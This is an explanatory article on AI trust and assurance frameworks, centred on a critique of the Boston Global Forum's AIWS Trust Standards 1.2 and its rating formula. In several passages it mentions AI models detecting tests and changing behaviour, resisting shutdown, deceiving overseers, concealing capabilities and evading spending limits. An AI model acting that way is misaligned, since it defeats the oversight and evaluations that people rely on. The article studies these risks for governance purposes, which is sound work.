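# Governance frameworks for trust in frontier, self-improving and multi-agent AI systems

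## What it means to trust an AI system

An AI trust framework is a set of arrangements meant to give people good reason to rely on an AI system, or good reason not to. These include written standards, tests, outside audits, certificates, public registries and monitoring of systems in use. Most of them come from older fields such as accountancy and aviation. Governments, standards bodies and research groups are now adapting them to AI, and have the most trouble with three kinds of system: the most advanced models, systems that help build their own successors, and groups of interacting AI agents. An agent is AI software that can act as well as answer, repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with the tools it has and checking the result. The voluntary AIWS Trust Standards, from the Boston Global Forum, are one attempt to cover all three kinds of system.

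Public confidence in AI companies is low. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the American public and 55% of the AI experts questioned had little or no confidence that companies would handle AI responsibly. Greater confidence would be an improvement only if the companies deserved it. If they are careless, the public's doubts are justified, and a campaign that removed those doubts would leave people worse off.

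### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude held by the person who relies on a system, while trustworthiness is a property the system can have whether or not anyone relies on it. Philosophers make the same distinction when discussing trust between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adds that trust always involves risk, since it would be unnecessary if good behaviour were guaranteed. Trust is also usually specific, taking the form "A trusts B to do X".

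Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) apply this three-part form to machines in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They call the X a contract, meaning any stated or unstated behaviour that the user counts on, such as accuracy, privacy or equal treatment. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model to that contract if they believe the model can keep it and accept the harm that may follow if it fails. The question "is this system trustworthy?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a contract, because a model can keep a contract about accuracy and break one about privacy. Trust also requires that the person has something at stake, so many experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not measure trust.

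People's trust in a system is justified when they trust it because the evidence of its trustworthiness is good, and would trust it less if the evidence got worse. Jacovi and colleagues use a closely related idea, warranted trust, which they define as trust caused by the model's trustworthiness. To test for it, they propose measuring how much users trust the model, making the model worse or replacing it with a perfect one, and measuring again. If the trust doesn't change, it was caused by something else. Their example of another cause is a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often come together, since both cost money, but the interface doesn't improve the predictions, so trust based on it is unwarranted even when the model is excellent.

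Evidence can also mislead, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which is rational given what the person knows, from well-grounded trust, where the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. A hospital that relies on an AI system after reading a careful audit has justified trust even if the auditors missed a fault. Audits and certificates can justify trust, but whether it is also well grounded depends on the system.

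Some writers define trustworthiness to include the evidence for it. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, quotes a definition from NIST, the US standards institute, under which an entity is trustworthy only when there is "sufficient evidence" for the trustworthiness it claims. By that definition, a sound system that nobody has examined is not trustworthy. This is a sensible rule for a buyer, who has only the evidence to go on. But it makes it hard to describe a good system that lacks documentation, or to ask whether a certificate tracks what it is supposed to. For those purposes, it works better to treat trustworthiness as a property of the system, separate from the evidence for it.

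Many philosophers hold that trust is more than reliance, because a person who lets you down can betray you, whereas a broken alarm clock can only disappoint you. On that view, it is imprecise to speak of trusting software. That may be right, but it makes little difference to the design of a framework, because an assessor has to find out whether the evidence supports relying on the system. Where it does make sense to speak of betrayal, the term applies to the company that sold the system.

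### A good system nobody trusts, and a popular one nobody has checked

Suppose a hospital has a program that catches nearly every invoice error, but the finance staff do not trust it and recheck every invoice by hand. The program is trustworthy, so the rechecking is wasted work, or what the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) calls "lost opportunities". The staff are being unreasonable if they have the program's error records and ignore them. If the vendor never produced any records, their caution fits the evidence they have, though it is mistaken about the program, and they need records from the vendor. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), people will either blindly accept or completely reject even a perfectly safe system if nobody understands it.

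People can trust a system, and be happy with it, even though no one has ever tested it. Consumer agents show how this can happen. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who use open-ended personal agents such as OpenClaw approve that use themselves, without the risk and compliance review that an employer would require, and that some of them may never have considered the risk. Users of an untested system do trust it, but they don't know whether it is trustworthy, and if it turns out to be, their trust was right only by luck.

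A million satisfied users are some evidence that an AI system can be trusted. Jacovi and colleagues regard data from real use as the most representative kind, but nobody controls which situations it covers, so a rare and severe failure may not have happened yet. Users would not notice other failures, such as a leak of private data.

The two cases can coexist in one market, and each makes the other worse. Papakonstantinou and colleagues explain this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Buyers who cannot tell a sound product from an imitation discount every seller's claims equally, so a careful firm cannot recover what it spent on care. Investors seem to be in the same position. In a small 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% agreed that firms with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to do well financially, but only 14% rated their own ability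 to assess the risks as good. Firms' own disclosures do not fix this. A firm that publishes its system's weaknesses reveals them to rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers, and readers cannot verify what it published.

### How the checking works

Most frameworks offer the same remedy: somebody produces evidence that outsiders can use. The terms for this overlap badly, so a hypothetical example helps to distinguish them. A company sells an AI purchasing agent that monitors a customer's stock levels, compares suppliers' offers and places orders. A hospital group is considering it and has two requirements: no order above a set limit may be placed without a person's approval, and no supplier may ever learn another supplier's prices.

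**Assurance** is evidence and argument, produced for others, that a system or organisation meets stated requirements. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology divides it into measuring, evaluating and communicating. The company measures by running the agent through a large batch of simulated orders and counting how often it breaks the limit. It evaluates by comparing the count with what the hospital asked for, and communicates by reporting the result in a form the hospital can follow. This is assurance even though, so far, the hospital has only the company's own account of the results.

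**Conformity assessment** is the procedure for determining whether a product or organisation meets a law or standard. It includes testing, inspection and certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) is the international reference for the vocabulary, and it classifies the work by who does it. A company's tests of its own product are first-party, even if a consultant whom it hires and controls runs them. A trial that a hospital runs before buying the product is second-party, because the hospital has an interest as a user. Tests by a laboratory with no stake on either side are third-party.

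In debates on advanced AI, an **audit** usually means an independent party's examination of a company's systems, practices and claims. ISO/IEC's definition is looser and also covers a company auditing itself. An auditor of the purchasing agent might read the order logs, try to persuade the agent to exceed its limit, and ask who inside the company can change that limit. The auditor then reports the findings, which can be partly favorable and partly unfavorable.

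**Certification** is a formal statement by a third party that a system or organisation meets a named standard. Here the hospital gets a certificate instead of a long report. Outside certifiers issue the certificates and ISO issues none, so no company can truthfully call itself "certified by ISO". If the company makes the same statement about itself, it is called a declaration. ISO/IEC use "attestation" to mean issuing any such statement, which can cause confusion because in computing an attestation is a signed, checkable statement of what software or model is running and in what state.

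One reason to trust a certifier is **accreditation**, which is official recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants it. In 2025, UKAS was taking applications from certifiers that wanted to assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily bad.

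The hospital now trusts the agent because of a certificate, the certificate because of a certifier, and the certifier because of an accreditation body. Much of the need for trust has moved from software to people. Jacovi and colleagues similarly describe trust based on a model's outward behaviour as, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme. In AI, certification and accreditation are still weak. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and found the quality of what they sell unclear. The government considered accrediting assurance firms generally but decided that the market was not mature enough. The UKAS programme is narrower because it concerns certifiers working to a single standard.

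### Three kinds of system that are hard to check

The points so far also apply to less advanced systems. Advanced AI adds problems that come from the purchasing agent's internal workings, what the agent can become, and whom it deals with.

**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, includes models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A model can therefore drop off the frontier without changing, as newer ones overtake it. Nobody fully knows what frontier models can do, because they are new. If the purchasing agent runs on one, the company can test how it places orders, but the same model may also be able to write code or get round a spending limit in a way no tester thought to try. More testing helps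 only so far, since Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that capable models are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour to it. The company also cannot look inside a model it rents. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has had its own audit.

**Recursive self-improvement** is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. The system in use therefore soon differs from the one that passed the tests. Ordinary updates already cause a mild form of this problem, because developers keep changing their products and an assessment can go out of date quickly. A system that takes part in its own improvement could change faster, and with less human judgement at each step, making it uncertain how long any certificate stays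 valid.

A purchasing agent that rewrites its own ordering rules after a bad deal is a much weaker case of self-improvement, because it changes itself without building anything more capable. But it is no longer the version the auditor examined. Alglave distinguishes between bounded and adaptive agents. Someone decides in advance what a bounded agent may see, which tools it may use and when it must stop, while an adaptive agent may take on new tools and roles within explicit rules. In principle, a tester can check a bounded agent against its limits, but for an adaptive agent the tester must also check the rules for changing. Alglave thinks even bounded agents are hard to build today, because language models can disregard their instructions.

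A **multi-agent system** consists of several AI agents whose actions affect one another, under one owner or many. They can interact through messages, payments or a shared file they can edit. Testers usually examine one agent at a time, but the outcome depends on the whole group. Suppose forty hospitals have bought the purchasing agent, and all forty copies notice the same sign of a coming glove shortage. Each orders early, within its limit and as its owner would wish, but together they empty the market and cause the shortage. An audit of any single copy would find nothing wrong, which is what Reid and colleagues mean when they write that failures "do not decompose across individual agents". Using copies makes the problem worse because all forty share the same flaws, whereas forty human buyers would not all go wrong in the same way. There may also be no single organisation with the authority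 to step in.

Reid and colleagues heard from industry that, in mid-2026, organisations seldom set out to build systems of connected agents, apart from coding tools that hand parts of a task to helper agents. But organisations expect their agents to interact more and more with those of customers and suppliers as these companies adopt them, and purchasing agents are obvious candidates for such interaction.

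The categories overlap. A team of coding agents that runs on a frontier model and works on that model's successor belongs to all three.

### Principles, standards and law

Proposals for dealing with these systems differ greatly in force, which the word "framework" tends to obscure. A **principle** states an aim. The British government's 2023 white paper has five, including fairness, safety and appropriate transparency. A company can quickly endorse all five, and nobody could show that it had failed them, because they don't specify how to achieve each aim or how to tell whether it has been achieved.

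A **voluntary standard** goes further by describing agreed practices. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known example, and the AIWS Trust Standards are also voluntary. A company that adopts such a standard has specific practices to follow, and outsiders can compare its conduct against them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". But the company can adopt only part of a voluntary standard, or drop it later, without having to explain why.

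A **certifiable standard** is a set of requirements written so that a third party can check each one and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is one. It covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate shows the hospital that the company has procedures for assessing and handling risk, but not whether this particular agent stays within its spending limit.

**Binding law** applies whether or not a company agrees to it, and an authority can punish a breach. The main example is the EU AI Act, whose duties include monitoring high-risk systems after sale and reporting serious incidents.

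A voluntary standard can become mandatory without any change to its text. ISO notes that in some industries a law or a contract makes certification compulsory. If the hospital group writes ISO/IEC 42001 into its tender, the standard becomes a condition of sale. Informal norms can also gain force over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats today's norms about access and disclosure as "soft law" that will shape what regulators can realistically demand later. The developers who set those norms now therefore have a good deal of influence over the rules they will one day face.

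## The AIWS Trust Standards and their trust rating

The Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Trust Standards 1.2* (2026) covers frontier models, self-improving systems and groups of agents in one fourteen-page document. It contains thirteen standards and a method for scoring systems out of 100. The Forum has published the method's weights and thresholds, so anyone can work out a system's score.

### A voluntary scheme from an advocacy body

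*Boston Global Forum* (2025), a profile by the New York University research institute NYU DRI, describes the Forum as a policy forum and convening platform. Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts, Nguyễn Anh Tuấn, and the Harvard professors Thomas Patterson and John Quelch co-founded it. Weldon (2025), writing for an association of risk professionals, dates its founding to 2012. The Forum is an advocacy body that promotes its own proposals for governing AI under the name AI World Society (AIWS). It has no public mandate, and its standards are voluntary.

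Version 1.2 names no individual authors. It is based on the Boston Global Forum's white paper *AIWS Trust Architecture for the AI Age* (2026), which credits the framework mainly to Nguyễn, the Forum's chief executive. The white paper also draws on scholarship by Patterson and by the MIT professors Alex Pentland and Nazli Choucri.

The scheme changed quickly in its first months. In February 2026, the Boston Global Forum (2026) announced a trust rating with grades from A to F and "red flag" indicators for unacceptable risks. The white paper of 15 March set out eight standards and replaced the letter grades with four tiers. Version 1.2 followed on 8 June, four days after the AI developer Anthropic published a warning that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors. Nguyễn (2026), in *When Intelligence Begins to Build Itself*, claims that the framework had addressed this problem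 before it became urgent. This is partly true, since version 1.1 already had some safeguards for self-improvement, but standards 11 to 13 are new in version 1.2.

The white paper sets a slower procedure for changing the standards: eight weeks of review by a working group, six weeks of public comment, and approval by at least 12 of the 17 members of the Standards Board. Only twelve weeks separate the white paper from version 1.2, so the new standards can hardly have completed this procedure. In another March paper, *AIWS Trust Architecture: An Introduction* (2026), the Forum describes the board as "under formation" and its members as proposed.

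The Trust Standards, which set out what a trustworthy system must do, are one of three layers. Trust Infrastructure is the means of applying them, such as monitoring, incident reporting and public dashboards. The Trust Order, which the white paper calls the Trusted Order, is a proposed international network whose members would recognise one another's ratings. System ratings also feed into indices for institutions and countries. A hospital's average rating across its AI systems would make up 40% of its institutional index, and a country's index would determine its standing in the network.

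The Forum acknowledges in the white paper that it cannot fine anyone, revoke a licence, or stop a company from deploying a system outside the network. It relies instead on publicity and loss of status. It would immediately suspend a member that falsified evidence, refuse to readmit it for at least 18 months, and record the violation permanently in a public register. These penalties could hurt a company that wins contracts because of its rating, but they don't affect one that has never joined. A company with something to hide has little reason to join.

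### The thirteen standards

Eight core standards apply to every system. Standards 9 to 13 add requirements for frontier systems, systems that can modify themselves or gain capabilities on their own, and groups of systems that coordinate.

| | Standard | Main requirement | Role in the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Reliability | The system works safely for its intended use | 16% |
| 2 | Transparency and Explainability | Users and auditors can understand what it does and where its limits are | 13% |
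| 3 | Accountability and Human Oversight | Identifiable people and institutions are responsible for it | 15% |
| 4 | Privacy and Data Dignity | It protects personal data and people's dignity | 12% |
| 5 | Security and Resilience | It withstands misuse and attack | 12% |
| 6 | Fairness, Truthfulness, and Information Integrity | It does not discriminate unjustifiably, its output is accurate and its data are sound | 14% |
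| 7 | Monitoring and Continuous Assurance | Checks continue while it is in use | 10% |
| 8 | Incident Reporting, Redress, and Learning | People can report failures, and the operator corrects them | 8% |
| 9 | Controllability and Corrigibility | People can correct it, interrupt it and shut it down, even after it has changed | Gate |
| 10 | Capability Boundedness and Disclosure | It stays within its tested capabilities and hides none | Gate |
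| 11 | Recursive Improvement Governance | People and independent reviewers approve self-improvement in advance | None |
| 12 | Multi-Agent Coordination Risk | Assessors also examine what several systems do together | None |
| 13 | Frontier Capability Registry and Trust Passport | Each frontier system has a verified identity, a record and a portable credential | None |

Most of the core standards have counterparts in other AI frameworks. Standard 6 is unusual because it requires a system to satisfy all three of a set of requirements that the Forum considers logically independent. A system can be accurate and still discriminate, for instance, or treat people equally while giving everyone wrong answers. Developers of generative AI must also measure how often their systems make things up and disclose the result.

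Standard 9 requires that a system be unable to alter the controls on it and have no incentive to resist or deceive the people overseeing it. The incentive requirement is much harder to check. A tester can find out whether the off switch works, but no established test shows that a system has no incentive to stop people from using it.

Standard 10 restricts a self-modifying system to capabilities that assessors have tested and approved, and any change in them must trigger a new assessment. The Forum regards concealing a capability as the most serious violation, because the other safeguards depend on knowing what the system can do. This includes concealment "by omission", but the Forum does not say whether the omission must be intentional. It is therefore unclear whether a developer that never looked for a dangerous capability, and so had nothing to disclose, would be in violation.

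Standard 11 permits recursive self-improvement if people authorise it and independent reviewers examine the changes before they take effect. The developer must disclose the objectives of the improvement, document the expected gains, and keep a complete record of every cycle.

The Forum also states a general rule, the **Trust Supremacy Principle**, that trust requirements take precedence over further growth in capabilities whenever those capabilities outgrow humanity's demonstrated ability to govern, verify and control them. The Forum summarizes this as "when intelligence and trust diverge, trust must lead", where "trust" has to mean trustworthiness. Under two related principles, a rating covers only verified capabilities, and capability must not grow faster than people can verify it.

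Trust Supremacy is less distinct from other positions in the debate over acceleration, pause, safety and alignment than the Forum suggests. Someone who wants development to stop until safety research catches up could accept the principle as it stands, and so could a developer who thinks verification is keeping pace. They would still disagree about whether capabilities have outgrown our ability to govern them, and version 1.2 offers no way to measure that ability.

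### Human-in-Command

Frameworks that require human oversight often don't specify how much the human has to do. The Forum distinguishes three arrangements. With a **human in the loop**, a person can step in at set points, as when a doctor reviews an AI diagnosis before anyone acts on it. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can halt it, as when an operator supervises a drone. Under **Human-in-Command**, only a person may make the decision, and AI may only inform it. In the white paper's example of criminal sentencing, an AI system may assess the defendant's risk, but the judge must decide the sentence, not just confirm one the system has produced.

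Human-in-Command applies to a list of especially serious decisions, including bail, the withdrawal of life support, emergency powers, the use of lethal force, the removal of a child from a family, and the denial of asylum. Version 1.2 adds decisions about whether, and how far, an AI system may improve its own capabilities. The rule applies to every decision on the list, however accurate the system is.

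The Forum goes beyond ordinary oversight because people tend to defer to machines. A judge with forty bail hearings in a day will often click "approve" when the software proposes a decision. The doctrine therefore requires software to be designed so that the system presents its analysis without formatting it as a decision, the person actively enters their own decision, and the records keep the two separate.

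These rules help, but they can't guarantee independent judgment. A judge who reads "high risk" can type "bail denied" with as little thought as pressing a button. Auditors could test for this by planting errors in the analysis and seeing how often judges notice. The Forum requires independent verification that the doctrine works in practice but doesn't specify a test.

Reserving decisions for people also has a downside when a machine would make them better. If a system predicted who would commit a crime on bail much more accurately than judges do, leaving the decision to judges would mean more crimes, more people in jail unnecessarily, or both. In the introduction to the framework, the Forum suggests that such decisions may be legitimate only if a human being bears responsibility for them. That argument is strong where the state punishes someone. It is weaker for triage after a mass-casualty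 event, which is also on the list, because injured people probably care more about surviving than about who decided the order of treatment.

### How the rating works

The AIWS Trust Rating applies to a specific system or deployment. For each of the eight core standards, assessors give three marks from 0 to 10. The Design mark (D) reflects whether the developer built the system to meet the standard, the Operation mark (O) whether it meets the standard in use, and the Evidence mark (E) whether independent evidence supports the assessment. The score for the standard is

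S = 0.25 × D + 0.35 × O + 0.40 × E.

All three marks use the same scale. A mark of 0–2 means that the system is inadequate, 3–4 that it meets the standard partially or inconsistently, and 5–6 that it appears adequate but has not been independently verified. A mark of 7–8 means that an independent party has confirmed that the system meets the standard, and 9–10 means best practice with continuous monitoring.

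Suppose the AI purchasing agent that a hospital group is thinking of buying has a complete safety specification that a laboratory has confirmed, earning it 8 for Design. Its low failure rate in use earns it a 7, but it gets 4 for Evidence because outsiders have tested only a few of the situations that matter. Its safety score is 2.00 + 2.45 + 1.60 = 6.05. Safety has a weight of 16%, so this contributes 9.7 of a possible 16 points to the total. The contributions of all eight standards add up to a rating between 0 and 100, which places the system in one of four tiers.

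| Rating | Tier | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | T1, "Fully Trusted" | Use in all domains; eligible for a Trust Passport |
| 60–79 | T2, conditionally trusted | Deployment with conditions; improvement plan within 90 days |
| 40–59 | T3, restricted | Non-critical uses only; corrective plan within six months |
| 0–39 | T4, not trusted | No deployment within the AIWS network |

Two rules can override the total. In high-risk contexts (elections, emergency healthcare, judicial decisions, national security and services for children), a system needs at least 7 on each of the three marks for safety, the three for accountability, and the three for fairness and truthfulness. If it misses any of these nine minimums, it drops to T3. Frontier and self-improving systems must also pass gates on standards 9 and 10, which are requirements they must meet whatever their other scores. A system that cannot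 independently demonstrate that it meets both standards gets no higher than T3, and a system confirmed to have concealed a capability is placed in T4.

An assessment takes 16 weeks. The deploying organisation spends four weeks documenting its own evidence. An AIWS-accredited laboratory then takes six weeks to review the code and logs and propose marks. Over the next four weeks, an auditor independent of both checks the Evidence marks. Finally, a panel of technical, ethical, legal and subject experts has two weeks to settle the score. The certificate is valid for 12 months unless a major change or a serious incident triggers a new assessment.

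Nobody appears to have completed this process. The white paper names the MIT Media Lab, the Alan Turing Institute and the Korean university KAIST as candidate laboratories, but this does not mean they were accredited or had agreed to take part. Its timetable had four pilot ratings in 2026, a report on the results by December, and the first Trust Passports in June 2029. In a March post, *AIWS Trust Architecture: A Journey Begins* (2026), the Forum said that none of the milestones it looked forward to, including the first pilot in Hanoi, had happened yet.

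Since then, the Boston Global Forum has announced mostly partners and institutions. The firms Vietnam Report and Media Tenor endorsed the framework and plan to promote the rating, according to the Forum's *Vietnam Report and Media Tenor Endorse AIWS Trust Architecture* (2026). In remarks the Forum published, the head of VNPT, a Vietnamese telecommunications group, offered to help develop it. In June, the Forum launched the Trust Order and its founding board in Tokyo, as it reported in *BGF at Interop Tokyo 2026* (2026). *AIWS: From Scientific Discovery to Human Advancement* (2026), which collects the Forum's news up to late November, includes a new observatory for monitoring powerful AI but no accredited laboratory or rated system.

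The pilots would be worth running, and the Forum deserves credit for setting the criteria for success in advance. The marks of different panel members should have a correlation of at least 0.80, assessors should choose the same band of the scale for at least 75% of test cases, and the tier should match experts' own judgment for at least three of the four systems. High correlation alone would not show that assessors agree. If one assessor always gave two points less than another, their marks would correlate perfectly, but their totals would differ by 20 points, a whole tier. The 75% criterion should detect most such cases.

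However, we would learn little from the pilots about the more advanced systems. The candidates are a clinical decision tool, a government service, a technology platform and a financial system, and the plan predates standards 11 to 13. Nguyễn gives the Forum's own Lumina Lab the job of developing tests for the frontier standards. That work would need outside review too, since the Forum says it "cannot validate its own methodology".

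### Testing the formula

A system that gets a 6 for every mark, the top of the "adequate but unverified" band, has a rating of 60, just enough for T2. Its owner may therefore deploy it with conditions, even though nobody independent has confirmed that it meets any of the standards. The Evidence marks should arguably be lower, since they are supposed to reflect independent evidence and there isn't any. If they were 2, the rating would fall to 44 and the system to T3. But the Forum uses the same scale for all three marks, and that scale allows an unverified system to get a 6 for its evidence.

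This result may be rare in practice, since a laboratory and an auditor will usually confirm or refute at least some of the organisation's claims. Raising the threshold for T2 to 61 would rule it out. An advantage of the same scale is that no mark can exceed 6 without independent confirmation, so an entirely unverified system cannot come close to T1.

The problem with the top tier, T1, is that a system can qualify despite a very low safety score. A system that scores 0 on safety and 10 on the other seven standards gets 84, which makes it "Fully Trusted" outside high-risk contexts. Safety has the largest weight, so completely failing any other single core standard wouldn't take an otherwise perfect system out of T1 either. Seven perfect scores are unrealistic, but a system with 9 on those seven standards and 3 on safety, meaning that its safety measures are incomplete or inconsistent, still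 gets 80.4 and is in T1. The "red flag" indicators in the February version might have caught such cases, but the later method has no general equivalent.

In high-risk contexts, the minimum marks would keep both of these systems out of T1. But the minimums don't cover privacy or security. An app for children could score 0 on privacy and 10 on everything else, meet every minimum, and be "Fully Trusted" with a rating of 88. An election system with no security could get the same result.

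The rating makes Human-in-Command much weaker. The doctrine forbids an AI system to decide a disability claim, however accurate it is, but the score counts the doctrine only as part of Standard 3, which has a weight of 15%. A program that decided disability claims by itself could therefore get 0 on that standard and 85 overall. It's unclear whether the minimum marks would apply, because the list of contexts in the rating rules does not mention disability claims, but a broader definition of high-risk contexts elsewhere in the document includes "high-impact public decisions".

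The gate for Standard 9 is stricter than a weight, but it still allows some use of a system that people cannot reliably control. A frontier system that fails the gate but otherwise rates highly goes into T3, which permits non-critical uses. This restriction offers little protection, because an uncontrollable system may not stay within the use its owner chose. Restricting use makes more sense for a system with an ordinary fault, such as a translation program that makes too many mistakes, which does little harm if people use it only for restaurant menus.

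A system can fail the gate because its developer has not yet produced independent evidence of control, or because testers have watched it resist being shut down. T3 is defensible in the first case if the system's other safeguards are good, but a system known to resist shutdown belongs in T4. The Forum already makes a similar distinction for Standard 10, where failure to show compliance leads to T3 and confirmed concealment leads to T4.

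Standards 11 to 13 are neither scored nor gated. For example, a developer might let a model revise its own training without the independent review that Standard 11 requires. If someone notices that the model has become more capable, the developer has to deal with Standard 10. Otherwise, the breach does not affect the rating. Groups of agents are not covered by even this partial safeguard. Forty hospitals could each have a purchasing agent in T1 while the agents together kept causing shortages. Assessors are supposed to consider the group under Standard 12, but their findings do not affect the score.

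### One score or several

A hospital manager choosing between ten AI products can't read ten audit reports closely, but can quickly compare ratings out of 100. The ratings also give vendors a reason to improve. Evidence carries substantial weight, since one extra point on every Evidence mark adds 4 points to the rating, compared with 2.5 for Design. The Forum exaggerates when it calls independent verification the "primary determinant" of the score, because Design and Operation together count for 60%, but high marks on those two also require independent confirmation. Because the formula is published, outsiders can demonstrate the rating's weaknesses, which they couldn't do if a vague seal of approval had the same ones.

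The main argument against a single score is that an average lets strengths compensate for weaknesses. A buyer might reasonably accept some trade-offs, such as poorer explanations in return for greater accuracy, but excellent paperwork does not make up for a fatal weakness such as being unsafe. The Forum recognises this by setting minimum marks and gates, though it applies them to only a few cases.

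The same thing happens inside Standard 6. In the framework's introduction, the Forum gives illustrative shares of 35% to fairness, 40% to truthfulness and 25% to data integrity. With those shares, a system that fails completely on fairness can still score 6.5 out of 10 on the standard, even though the Forum says a system must satisfy all three parts to meet it.

A number also looks more exact than the judgments behind it. The Forum justifies each weight with a phrase, such as "fundamental rights protection" for privacy, but doesn't explain why privacy gets 12% rather than 15%. Some of the marks are hard to interpret. For accountability, assessors consider how often people override the system. A low rate could mean that the system is very good or that nobody is paying attention, and the Forum doesn't say which rate deserves a high mark. For incident reporting, assessors look at the percentage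 of incidents that people report and resolve, which they can't calculate without knowing how many incidents went unreported.

Separate scores avoid some of these problems. IEEE, the engineering association, has defined a method that scores an AI system separately on seven principles, including accountability, privacy and technical robustness. The IEEE Standards Association has also announced a joint specification that grades systems on six principles and could be the basis for a trust label. Buyers are less likely to overlook a bad safety score when it is shown separately. But seven scores are harder to compare than one, and buyers in a hurry may well average them.

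The Forum could combine the two approaches by publishing the total together with the eight scores behind it, and requiring at least 5 on every core standard for T1 or T2. Buyers would still have one number to compare, and the systems rated 80.4, 84, 85 and 88 would all drop to T3 or below.

### Love, creativity, nobility and wisdom as invariants

The Forum argues that controlling a self-improving system is not enough, because its purpose could also drift. Version 1.2 therefore requires every cycle of self-improvement to preserve four values, "Love, Creativity, Nobility, and Wisdom", along with the primacy of human dignity, as an "invariant objective". The concern is reasonable, because a system that remains easy to switch off could still pursue worse aims with each version until someone notices.

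An invariant is something that stays the same through every change. To check one, an assessor needs a definition, a way to measure it before and after the change, and a rule for how much difference is acceptable. Version 1.2 provides none of these for the four values. Nguyễn describes the values as the basis of the Lumina Lab's work, but the lab's planned tests of self-improving systems concern capabilities, coordination, control and disclosure. The values also do not affect the rating.

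Assessors could measure some behaviour related to qualities such as wisdom and love. For wisdom, they might check whether a system admits uncertainty and advises against rash decisions. For love, they might study whether it considers the interests of a lonely person who talks to it every day, even when that means encouraging the person to spend less time with it. Human judges could compare answers from the old and new versions of a system to the same questions, without knowing which version gave which answer. If the judges agreed well enough, they could detect a change for the worse.

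That would be useful, but it would show only that the system's behaviour on those questions had not deteriorated. The requirement is about the system's objective, which testers can only infer from behaviour, and a capable system may behave differently when it recognises a test. The judges might also disagree about what the words mean. "Nobility" could suggest self-sacrifice to one judge and dignity or high rank to another. It is also strange to require creativity of every self-improving system, since a hospital would not want its purchasing agent to find creative ways around spending limits.

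As they stand, the four values express an aim, so an assessor could not show that a system had failed to preserve them. Human dignity is more practical to assess because the white paper proposes a Human Dignity Impact Statement for high-impact systems, in which the developer would explain how the system may affect people's autonomy, vulnerable groups, and the decisions reserved for people. If the developer wrote a new statement for each version, an assessor could compare it with the previous one and challenge any changes.

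## Certification: what a certificate shows

No system appears to have an AIWS certificate yet, but companies can already buy several other certificates for their AI. The certifier may examine how a company manages AI, a product it sells, or an agent in operation. A buyer who confuses these may, for example, mistake good evidence about a company's management of AI for evidence about its product.

### What the certifier examines

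In the example of the company that sells an AI purchasing agent to hospitals, a certifier could check the company's procedures for finding and handling risks. It could test one version of the software before sale, for example on how accurately it compares suppliers' offers. Or it could test the agent as one hospital group runs it, with that group's spending limit, supplier list and email access. Testing before sale is not enough to show how the software will behave in a hospital, because a version that is harmless when it can only draft orders may be dangerous when it can also pay invoices.

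| What the certifier examines | Typical evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation's management | Policies, risk records, interviews with staff | The company follows its procedures, and its agent still exceeds the spending limit |
| A product | Tests of one version under stated conditions | A customer connects it to tools that nobody tested |
| A deployed agent | Attacks on the running agent, logs, permissions | The company changes the agent, or runs others that nobody tested |

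Certifiers sell these services separately. BSI, the British standards body, has one service for checking claims about an AI system's performance, another for the EU AI Act's rules on biometric systems, and another for agents. A company can also hold several credentials. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management, an AIUC-1 certificate for its agents, and a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data.

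### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation controls the AI it develops, sells or uses. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, decide what to do about them, make someone responsible for doing it, keep records, and correct what goes wrong. The certifier checks that these procedures exist and that staff follow them.

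An auditor might ask the purchasing-agent company how it knows the agent respects spending limits. The company could show a risk register that lists overspending, along with the name of the engineer responsible, monthly test results, and the minutes of a meeting about a recent rise in failures. All this would count in the company's favour, even though the results show that the agent sometimes exceeds its limit. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, and certifiers do not have to test the agent themselves. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a firm that sells AI security testing, lists ISO/IEC 42001 as having no technical testing.

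The certificate therefore doesn't show how accurate a model is, whether an attacker can manipulate it, or what dangerous things it can do. It is indirect evidence about these, since a company with good procedures is more likely to find and fix faults. But a buyer can't tell from the certificate how much more likely. The buyer should also check which systems the certificate covers, since one that covers only the company's scheduling software is irrelevant to its purchasing agent.

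ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers, in July 2025. IEC (2025) explains that it adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. The new standard covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, checks between full audits, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. It also has a binding annex on how long an audit should take, which matters because certifiers compete for clients and a shorter audit is cheaper.

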